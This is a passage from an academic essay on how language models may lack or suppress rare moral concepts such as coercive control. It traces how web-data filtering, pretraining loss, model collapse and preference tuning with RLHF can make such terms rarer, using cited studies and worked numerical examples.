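*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar gap, though not in every test, between recognising what a character thinks or knows and applying that knowledge. On one benchmark, Llama, a model from Meta, scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, Qwen, a model from Alibaba, did better on the task that was supposed to be harder. Models could also recover part of the loss, so some of the failures do not come from a lack of ability.

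*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven" and relates the unevenness to the statistics of their training data. It cites a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, do much better. Their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as text, though, and a rare moral term is unlikely text even when it is the right answer.

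These experiments show that a model can define a concept and still fail to apply it. None of them uses a moral concept, however, and their results can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot would fail to recognize coercive control.

### The four kinds of gap in a model

Which of these steps a model fails is a clue to whether a concept is absent, unshared, refused or crowded out. If a concept is absent, there is no word to define or put on a list, so a tester can only describe several cases and see whether the model groups them together and separates them from harmless ones.

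A concept that isn't widely shared may be missing from the model's training text, or the model may know the word only in its mainstream sense. The obvious way to check is to give the model the group's own definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) did this for current models, including GPT-6 Astra, using documents such as contracts, which often give familiar words special meanings. In the contract tests, a model answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. Accuracy reached 95% when a model drafted a short explanation of the word from the source document, but only 71% when the model answering the questions wrote the explanation from its own prior knowledge. So if a community uses a word in its own way, giving the model something the community has written is likely to help more than asking it to think harder about the word.

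With a refused concept, the model can define the term and select it correctly but will not apply it to the user's husband, perhaps because its developers trained it not to judge someone after hearing one side. The tester can present the same facts as an exercise from a social-work textbook. If the model names coercive control in the exercise but not in the conversation, it has the concept, and something about the conversation prevents it from using it. Mollema mentions a related refusal, in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, replied that it could not answer when reporters asked who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was.

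If a model has the concept of coercive control but defaults to jealousy, it will describe the story as jealousy when asked an open question and choose coercive control when given a list that includes both. Offering the list is the same check as mentioning coercive control to the police officer who wrote down "jealous boyfriend". If the model chooses jealousy even from the list, the tester could add a slap to the story. If the answer then changes to abuse, the model is using a concept of abuse that requires violence, whatever definition it gave earlier.

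### Measuring the gap

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a general formula for a deficit, |*I* − *A*|, where *I* is the ideal condition and *A* the actual one. For hermeneutical injustice, *I* is all the collective interpretive resources and *A* is the part a given person can access. For willful ignorance, *A* is the part a hearer chooses to use. For contributory injustice, the deficit is the part of a marginalised group's resources that never enters the collective stock. They then use economists' measures of inequality to measure how such deficits are distributed across groups, and try this on a simulated recommender system. They acknowledge that these measures leave out some of what makes the injustice wrong.

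The formula has a more specific problem with absent concepts. According to Fricker, nobody had the concept of sexual harassment in 1974, so it was not among the collective resources and Carmita Wood could not be denied access to it. The formula therefore gives her a deficit of zero. It can count a deficit when some groups have a concept that others lack, but only if "collective" covers everything that any group has, whereas Fricker meant what all the groups share.

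The four steps could be used to measure a deficit in a language model. Suppose a model picks coercive control from a list of concepts in 90 of 100 suitable cases, but names it unprompted in only 30. If the first rate measures whether the concept is available to the model and the second measures whether the model uses it, the deficit is 0.9 minus 0.3, or 0.6. That number means little by itself, because the model may rarely name any concept unprompted. It would suggest unfairness if the deficit for jealousy, or for harms that mostly affect powerful people, were much smaller.

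A single number also doesn't show whether the model offered nothing or something misleading. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for online advertising. Deprivation occurs when a useful concept does not reach an audience, and distortion occurs when the audience keeps receiving a narrow or sensational version. The paper illustrates this with British surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987, in which people who had seen the campaign reported moderate or no change in their behaviour more often than substantial change. A chatbot deprives the woman of a concept if it offers her general sympathy, and gives her a distorting one if it explains her husband's jealousy to her.

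### Do models have gaps at all?

One can object that a large model contains more minority vocabulary than any person could learn. Few people outside Ghana can define *ntoro*. This is a good answer to the claim in *Equity Bias* that AI systems lack the concepts, at least where enough text discusses the concept. It also counts against Dogkas's argument in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* that models treat minority perspectives as statistical noise and filter them out, because a chatbot could not define *okra* if training had filtered it out completely.

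People need more than vocabulary to make sense of their experiences. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, distinguishes three kinds of exclusion: from forming interpretive resources, from gaining access to them and from applying them. A model with a large vocabulary improves access for people who know what to ask. A dictionary with an entry for sexual harassment would not have helped Wood unless she had known where to look.

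Another objection is that a model cannot do anyone an injustice because it knows nothing and has no prejudices. Dogkas agrees that models hold no moral beliefs but still thinks that relying on them produces hermeneutical injustice. These views are consistent because Fricker's account does not require a prejudiced hearer. A printed form with a box for "personal reasons" and none for harassment could have cost Wood her benefits just as the official did. Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers", but the argument does not depend on that claim. The objection does affect who is responsible, and it is more accurate to say that models pass on hermeneutical injustice than that they commit it. A form cannot be willfully ignorant, and Kay and colleagues apply that charge to the people who build and oversee AI systems and leave a misreading in place after seeing evidence of it.

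The hardest objection for Mollema is that answering in common terms may be the right default. He accepts that ChatGPT need not give Akan answers by default, though he thinks the present practice makes genuine pluralism between cultures impossible. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify the disagreement. It defines erasure as de-emphasizing some target in an output that is meant to reflect a certain base of knowledge. Anyone who calls an output erasure must also name an alternative that would do less to reproduce an undesirable social pattern.

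That alternative is hard to name in the Akan example. Many traditions have a view about what gives life to the body. An answer that added only the Akan view would leave out the others, and an answer that listed them all would be useless to most people. People could also disagree about what knowledge the answer should draw on, since someone who asks this question may simply want physiology. In the woman's case, the alternative is one more sentence, based on knowledge that anyone who advises on relationships ought to have. She also has something to lose if the answer omits it. The Akan case would be more like hers if a Ghanaian user described a family dispute that depended on *ntoro* and received advice that made no sense without it.

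### Inherited gaps and new distortions

When a model fails to name coercive control, it may not have learned that failure from the writers of its training text. One could check by giving people the same description the model was given, or by looking at how those writers describe controlling husbands. If advice columnists mostly write about jealousy in such cases and the model does too, it probably learned this from them.

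Some failures probably did not come from people in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same models to classify what they had written. GPT-4o's incoherence score was 0.64, again on a scale where 1 equals guessing, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. A writer who misunderstands a concept usually misunderstands it consistently, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned this fault from any writer. Midjourney's pictures seem to mix the two kinds of failure. The smile came from modern photographs, but the system put it on conquistadors and Aztecs standing side by side.

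In a conference talk, Wang (2026) argues that some predictive models construct revised versions of social concepts that can replace people's existing ones. Kay and colleagues describe a possible case from the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi's work. Some healthcare systems use software to score patients' risk of misusing opioids, and Pozzi argues that the scores determine what "addiction" means without anyone having decided it. Doctors and patients already had a concept of addiction, so nothing was missing until the score replaced it. Training a model on more text by patients might fill a gap inherited from its earlier training data, but it would not remove a category that the software had introduced.

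A model can also worsen an imbalance in its training data. In the imaginary corpus of passages about a controlling man, nine writers in ten called his behaviour jealousy. A chatbot that always gave the most probable name would output "jealousy" every time and never use the other writers' names for it.

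## How rare moral vocabulary fares in pretraining

The imaginary corpus of passages about a controlling man was based on the assumption that some writers use the term "coercive control" and that a developer has collected their writing. But much of what people say about controlling partners never goes online, and filters delete a large part of what does. A base model, which has had only pretraining, has to learn the term from what is left.

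### From the web to the corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. Some people's writing is much easier to find there than others'. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot. About half the pages they sampled came from servers in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where writers live, but newer corpora are uneven too. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found some text for every combination of region and cultural topic it checked, but the amount differed more than a hundredfold between regions.

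C4's developers deleted every document containing a word from a blocklist originally written to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. One of the words was "sex", so the filter would have deleted a woman's account of a husband who demanded sex. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned other kinds of identity.

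The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English, against 6.2% of those it labelled white-aligned English. The classifier's errors make this comparison less reliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers to check a sample. At every level of classifier confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

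Another kind of filter scores documents by how much they resemble text that developers consider good. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random pages of Common Crawl. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small, and together the school and area characteristics explained about 14% of the variation in scores. The scores had little to do with accuracy, since reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well.

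They also found that opinion pieces with a first- or second-person pronoun scored 5 percentage points lower, other things being equal, and that doubling the length added 9 points. People usually describe their own marriages in the first person and often briefly, while a law-review article on coercive control is long and impersonal. A filter like this could keep most uses of the term "coercive control" and delete many plain descriptions of the behavior it refers to.

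Word lists now account for less of the filtering in at least some open corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, states that blocklists of web addresses removed about 1% of the web pages, and all the rule-based steps together removed 76%. Quality classifiers can then remove most of what remains. The web text for the earlier OLMo 2 was the top 10% of an already cleaned pool, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the classifier that ranked this pool was trained to recognize good text from instructions paired with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It might score a charity's page explaining coercive control highly, but not a distressed post about a husband.

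Other developers select for educational value. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring documents by their suitability for primary and grade school, then keeping the top 50% in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next. Few pages about abusive marriages would be suitable for children that young. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style could raise its educational score. A rubric printed in *TBDFiltering* (2026) for language models that rate web text gives grammar, clarity and structure as much weight as information. It also lists a "wall of text", which is how people in distress often write, among the signs of low quality.

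Developers have good reason to filter, because much of the web is spam or gibberish. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text. It also finds that they respond to irrelevant features such as length, and that the best cutoff depends on how much computing power a developer has. So a document below the cutoff may still be good.

Deas and colleagues give the best evidence of how the selection of pretraining data disadvantages a minority. Their classifier labelled 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus, as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. The classifier's errors affect both figures, but its error rates would have to differ greatly between the two corpora to explain a thirtyfold gap. Of the 16 filters the researchers tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in this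 dialect than in white mainstream English. Most of the filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. The researchers therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

Filters also differ in whom they affect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of named people several filters removed. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while a quality filter modelled on popular web pages removed 33.1% and 44.6%. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the blocklist but not for the quality filters, which account for most of the removals.

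For a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, sometimes because it was first-person testimony. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole web.

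These audits cover dialects, names and mentions of identity, but none counts a moral term before and after filtering. They therefore show whose writing filters remove, but not which concepts are lost with it. A deleted post in African American Language may or may not have contained a concept that white readers lack. For most commercial chatbots, nobody outside the company could do the count. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a strategy for removing harmful text from pretraining data.

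### The loss function and the context of a word

The penalty that pretraining reduces, averaged over a corpus of *T* tokens, is called the loss. With θ standing for the model's parameters, it is:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position *t* in the corpus, and *x*ₜ is the token at that position. The vertical bar means "given", and the term after it stands for all the text before *x*ₜ.

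Suppose *N* passages have the same kind of context, and *n* of them use a rare term where the rest use a common one. If the model gives the rare term probability *p* and the common one 1 − *p*, its total penalty for this word choice is −*n* log *p* − (*N* − *n*) log(1 − *p*). The slope of this curve is −*n*/*p* + (*N* − *n*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *n*/*N*, so the penalty is lowest when *p* equals the term's frequency in that context. The term's frequency in the whole corpus affects the best *p* only if the model cannot tell the contexts apart.

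In a new invented corpus, 1,000 passages describe a partner who checks phones and forbids visits. The writer says "jealous" in 950 of them and "coercive control" in 50. Forty of the passages come from legal or advocacy writing, and 30 of those use the rare term. The other 960 are ordinary posts, stories and advice columns, and 20 of those use it. A model that ignored context would do best by giving "coercive control" a probability of 5% everywhere, for a total penalty of about 199, treating each label as one token and using natural logarithms. A model that distinguished the two kinds of writing would give the term 75% in legal and advocacy passages and 2.1% in the others, which would reduce the penalty to about 120. Pretraining adjusts a model to lower this penalty, so it pushes the model towards making that distinction.

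Such a model can continue a lawyer's brief correctly, and it could probably define the term. But a woman who writes that her husband gets upset when she sees her sister is using the register in which the term has a probability of 2.1%. Preference tuning starts from these probabilities, though it can change them.

Filtering can make this worse. Suppose a quality filter keeps all 40 legal and advocacy passages and a random half of the rest. The rare term's overall frequency then rises from 5% to 7.7% (40 of 520 passages). Its frequency in ordinary writing is still 2.1%, and the model has 10 ordinary examples to learn from instead of 20. A developer who checked only the overall frequency would think the corpus had improved.

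The example is simplified, which could make it too pessimistic. Almost every real context is unique, so a model cannot count identical passages and has to generalise from similar ones. It may learn from legal writing that checking phones and forbidding visits belong together, and apply this to a plain description. It may also pick up finer cues in ordinary writing, and give the term a higher probability when a husband also takes his wife's bank card. The loss shows which probabilities would fit the corpus best, but not how a particular network will treat a message it has never seen.

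Studies of base models give some reason for optimism. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 37 versions of a small OLMo-2 model saved early in its training. For each version, he trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, to tell apart the two sentences in a pair. Sentences that differed in one moral word, such as "betrayed" against "greeted", became separable after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. It took about 5,000 steps when the moral meaning depended on the combination of words, as in a pair where a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

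A classifier based only on which words were present got 63% of the harder pairs right. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three kinds of pair and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the decisive words, and reports that they still worked. So the model had learned something more general than a list of bad words. But the tests use only common words, such as "protect" and "humiliate", which appear in every register.

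*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models distinguished five broad areas of moral concern before any later training. This is weak evidence that a model has learned a rare moral term, since it could classify a husband's controlling behavior as harm and still continue the passage with "jealous" instead of the rarer term. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting that a text is morally relevant from representing how moral categories differ.

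### How many examples a model needs

Twenty ordinary passages may be too few for a model to learn from. The best evidence on how many are needed concerns facts rather than moral concepts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the researchers found that this relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but by the researchers' estimate, models of that time would have needed to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model look up documents while it answered reduced the problem.

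A language model that lacks a moral concept probably still has room to store it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A 500-character definition of coercive control takes 4,000 bits uncompressed, less than one three-millionth of that capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would leave even more room.

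A model with enough capacity to store a rare item may still not learn it. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. Pretraining usually involves far fewer passes, often only one or two. The source of a text can matter too. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models stored considerably more when each training text began with the name of its website, because they could learn which sites were rich in knowledge. If that carries over to ordinary pretraining, a model might learn a concept better from an encyclopedia's site than from a neglected forum full of spam.

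These results may not apply directly to moral concepts. A model cannot work out someone's date of birth from other facts, so it has to see the date in training. But a model that has never seen the phrase "coercive control" could infer much of its meaning from the two words and what it has read about domestic abuse, so a concept may need fewer examples than a fact. On the other hand, a concept may be harder to apply, because the woman's message does not name it, whereas a quiz question names its subject.

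Even counting the examples is harder for a moral concept. Kandpal and colleagues could search for documents that mentioned a person or place. A search for "coercive control" would miss documents that describe the pattern without naming it, and would count documents that only use the phrase in a list of course titles.

Later work has not closed this gap. *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that earlier studies of rare knowledge had focused on memorising facts, and introduces a test of common-sense reasoning about obscure people and things. This is closer to using a concept, but the test covers rare subjects rather than rare ideas. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and concluded that failures on rare and cultural knowledge persist and remain poorly understood. Researchers would have to vary the number and register of passages that use a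 moral term, then test the resulting models on plain descriptions, to settle the question for moral vocabulary.

### Training on model output

Models produce a growing share of the text on the web, so later models train partly on the output of earlier ones. This started before chatbots, as the largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the best-known study of the effect, on what is called model collapse. In that study, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when models train repeatedly on model output, the tails of the original distribution, which contain the rare cases, disappear.

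Chance alone can make a rare term disappear when models learn from other models' writing. Suppose a model has learned to use "coercive control" in 2.1% of passages and writes 960 new ones. The term will appear in about 20 of them, though 15 or 25 would not be surprising, and the next model will learn whatever rate results. If the count ever reaches zero, the term cannot return, because later models will never see it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies chains of this kind with simulated coin tosses. In the invented example here, the chance that the term eventually disappears is 47 in 48, but the process would take nearly 200 rounds of training on average.

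The loss is much faster if each model generates text at a "temperature" below 1, a common setting that makes probable words more probable and rare ones rarer. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds of each word against its alternative to the power 1.25. The table shows the effect in the example, ignoring chance and assuming each model is trained only on the previous one's output.

| | Rate of "coercive control" in ordinary passages | Rate in legal and advocacy passages |
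|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 2.1% | 75% |
| After one round | 0.8% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 0.2% | 85% |
| After three rounds | 0.05% | 90% |

After three rounds, the term would appear an average of about 0.5 times in 960 ordinary passages, but it would have become more common in legal and advocacy writing, where it was already the usual choice.

Real developers do not train only on the last model's output, a fact central to much of the dispute about model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes training on fully synthetic data from training on a mixture of real and generated text. It examines whether keeping some of the original data can prevent total collapse, in which a model loses all information about the original distribution. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026),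 several studies have found that keeping earlier real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. If so, the table shows a worst case.

A rare term can also decline without disappearing. If half the passages in every round came from human writers and half from the previous model, the rate in ordinary writing would settle at about 1.25% instead of falling to zero, and models would use the term about 40% less often than the human writers did. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* addresses this kind of partial loss by forecasting the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases will drop below a chosen fraction of its original level.

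Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) contrasts researchers who define collapse as a catastrophic drop in overall performance with others who measure how much of the original variety is lost. By the first definition, the danger may well be small. A model that always wrote "jealous" in the ordinary passages would match the human writers in 940 of 960 cases, the best score possible with a single word, so a developer who tracked accuracy would see nothing wrong.

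*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, argues that marginalised communities would suffer from model collapse first and most severely, even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that others have exaggerated the general danger. This is plausible for small languages, the paper's main concern, because they have little text. It is less certain for a moral term in English, because the research on collapse relies largely on simplified distributions and image generators and doesn't follow a moral concept from one model to the next. Charities and lawyers also keep publishing new text that uses the term "coercive control", whereas a concept that circulates mainly in conversation or in a few old forum posts has no such supply.

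## How preference tuning changes which moral words a model uses

A base model that fitted the invented corpus about controlling partners would give "coercive control" a probability of about 2.1% in ordinary writing and "jealous" about 97.9%. Preference tuning can lower the probability of "coercive control" almost to zero or raise it above 50%, depending on which answers raters prefer.

### From ratings to a tuned model

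Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the mathematics of the usual form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before raters compare any answers, developers train the base model on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model that learns to predict the raters' choices is called the reward model, and it gives any answer a score *r*. Developers choose the scores so that this formula predicts the choices as well as possible:

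P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If one scores a point higher, it predicts that they will choose that answer 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model might drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

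Rafailov and colleagues, whom Xiao and colleagues credit, worked out which model strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete answer. The model gives this answer with probability π_ref(y|x) before the last step and π*(y|x) after it. The answer's score is r(x,y), and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we must still divide by the total over all answers to make the probabilities add up to 1.

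Suppose a woman describes her husband's rules in plain words and the model has only two possible answers, identical except that one names jealousy and the other coercive control. Before tuning, the odds of the coercive control answer are 1 to 47. Tuning multiplies those odds by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is that answer's reward minus the other's. With β = 0.5, a reward one point lower reduces the answer's probability from 2.1% to about 0.3%, and a reward one point higher raises it to about 13.6%.

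| Reward for "coercive control" compared with "jealous" | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.0001% |
| Equal | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 point higher | 5.5% | 13.6% | 99.8% |
| 2 points higher | 13.6% | 53.7% | almost 100% |

A strong penalty (β = 1) keeps a rare term rare even if raters like it. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), how often the model uses the term depends almost entirely on the raters' preference, so the term becomes more common only if most of them favour it.

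Even if the rarer term had a probability of 13.6%, a chatbot that always chose the most likely word would produce "jealous" every time. With β = 0.5, it would switch only if the rarer term's reward were at least 1.93 points higher than the reward for "jealous", which means raters would have to prefer the rarer term in about 87% of comparisons.

Raters may also have few chances to express that preference, because the answers they compare come from the model itself. If each answer has a 2.1% chance of using the term, only about 4% of pairs will contain it. In the other 96%, raters can only choose between two answers about jealousy.

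### Whose preferences the reward model learns

A single reward model usually learns from many raters, without information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users save a little time, but a poor student who doesn't hear about the grant may miss her chance to go to college.

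A reward model fitted to raters' pooled choices provably ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. The score reflects how often raters prefer an answer but not how much the choice matters to them.

Preference tuning can also make a model less likely to name coercive control, even when naming it is more useful on average. In a hypothetical group of 100 raters, 20 have lived with a controlling partner. For them, an answer that names coercive control is 10 points more useful than one about jealousy. For the other 80, the jealousy answer is 1 point more useful, perhaps because it sounds less accusing. On average, naming coercive control is better by 1.2 points. But the reward model is trained only on which answer each rater chose, and 80% chose jealousy, so it gives the answer naming coercive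 control a reward 1.39 lower. With β = 0.5, the probability of that answer falls to 0.13%.

Collecting more comparisons would not help here. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine which answer has the higher average value. Pooling does give the right ranking under some conditions, such as when raters' differences amount to similar random noise on every answer. A term that matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest does not meet that condition. Giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because the people with the most extreme preferences may be wrong or dangerous. For example, a man who furiously objects to any criticism of husbands would also get more weight.

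### Majorities and familiar wording

Xiao and colleagues find a problem that would remain even if the reward model represented its raters perfectly. Suppose 73% of raters prefer "coercive control", which corresponds to a reward lead of one point. With β = 1, the formula has the tuned model use the term in 5.5% of its answers, rather than the 73% one might want, because it multiplies the raters' preference by the base model's low starting probability. An answer that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the raters prefer. They call this preference collapse.

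To see how close real models come to this, they had two small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers to the same prompts. The starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that much of this imbalance comes from length, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. The result therefore shows that lopsided starting points are common, but gives little evidence of whether the less probable answers express minority views.

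Raters' preferences in wording could add to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically prefer familiar text, partly because it is easier to process. They write the reward as r = r_true + α log π_ref(y|x), plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

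The test of whether α is above zero used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α, the weight of typicality in these ratings, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality.

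Those estimates depend on the rating scale and on how the researchers measured probability, so they do not transfer directly to the two-answer example. But a smaller value still shows the effect. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and two equally useful answers, the power is 1.5. In ordinary writing, "coercive control" falls from 2.1% to 0.3%, the same drop as if raters had scored it one point lower. In legal and advocacy writing, where it starts at 75%, it rises to 84%. A preference for familiar wording would therefore make the term more common where readers already know it and rarer elsewhere.

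The test has a weakness, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Clear writing is often typical, so raters who choose typical answers may be rewarding clarity. Familiar words can also express an unfamiliar concept. "He is controlling you, and the rules are all part of it" contains no rare words, and it might help the woman more than a technical term would.

### Measured losses of variety

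Experiments on real models mostly measure how varied the output is overall, rather than how the use of particular words changes. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues (2024), which found that models produce less diverse output after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, similarly describes the output of RLHF models as skewed towards likelier answers.

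The closest evidence on concepts comes from Murthy, Ullman and Hu's *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024). They compared five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models, where one model in each pair had been preference-tuned and the other had not. They used each model to simulate a population, by changing the prompt or raising the randomness of its output, and tested whether the simulated individuals had different concepts or only gave noisy answers.

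In one test, 150 simulated people each named a colour twice for 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". If answers differ more between people than between one person's two attempts, the population contains real differences; otherwise, everyone may share the same associations. Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure of these differences, and no model scored close to that. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by 0.495 on average, although the tuned Gemma model was an exception when the researchers varied only the randomness. The researchers excluded two untuned models that gave too many invalid answers, which left only three complete pairs of tuned and untuned models. Several models linked "jealousy" with green, apparently because English speakers talk of being green with jealousy.

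The other test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered it by about 0.08 in the models. Unlike people, the models did not show more varied concepts of politicians than of animals, and Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers' tuning targets political topics in particular.

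These losses are modest compared with the gap between any model and people, so preference tuning can't be the main reason the models lacked variety. The researchers also caution that they tested only small models and simple English tasks. Colours and finches are very different from marriage, but the study measures differences between concepts, whereas many others measure only differences in wording.

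*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the open Olmo 3 models through successive stages of tuning to find which stage reduces the diversity of their output. It covers 13 models and 15 tasks, and uses four measures of diversity. Two of the model lines went through the same sequence of methods with different data and lost different amounts of diversity, so the choice of training data matters as well as the method. The study also finds that the loss lies in the models' parameters and is not caused by making them write out their reasoning before they answer.

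The best-known claim that models have become alike is in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but a weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. There were also many rarer images, such as a glacier. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

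Jiang and colleagues judged the similarity of answers by comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% of the pairs still exceeded the original threshold for convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers to one prompt exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also respond alike, for example by saying that time is a river.

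For a rare moral term, the number of clusters of answers matters less than the size of the largest cluster. In the original team's data, a river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of answers. A user who asks once will probably get that metaphor, even if the model could produce many others. These tests also don't show which stage of training made the answers similar.

### Safety filters and a group's own words

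Developers often combine raters' preferences with rules about unsafe content. In her bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Mockaitytė (2025) warns that such rules could silence marginalised groups. She gives the example of a community that has reclaimed a slur. If the rules heavily penalise the word during training wherever it occurs, the model may refuse to discuss the community's problems in the community's own vocabulary.

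Suppose a reclaimed word has a 50% probability in a conversation between members of the group, and a rule takes 5 points off any answer that contains it, regardless of context. With β = 0.5, the formula gives a new probability of about 0.005%. The same penalty on a word for a sexual act could make it harder for a chatbot to answer a wife who describes what her husband forces her to do.

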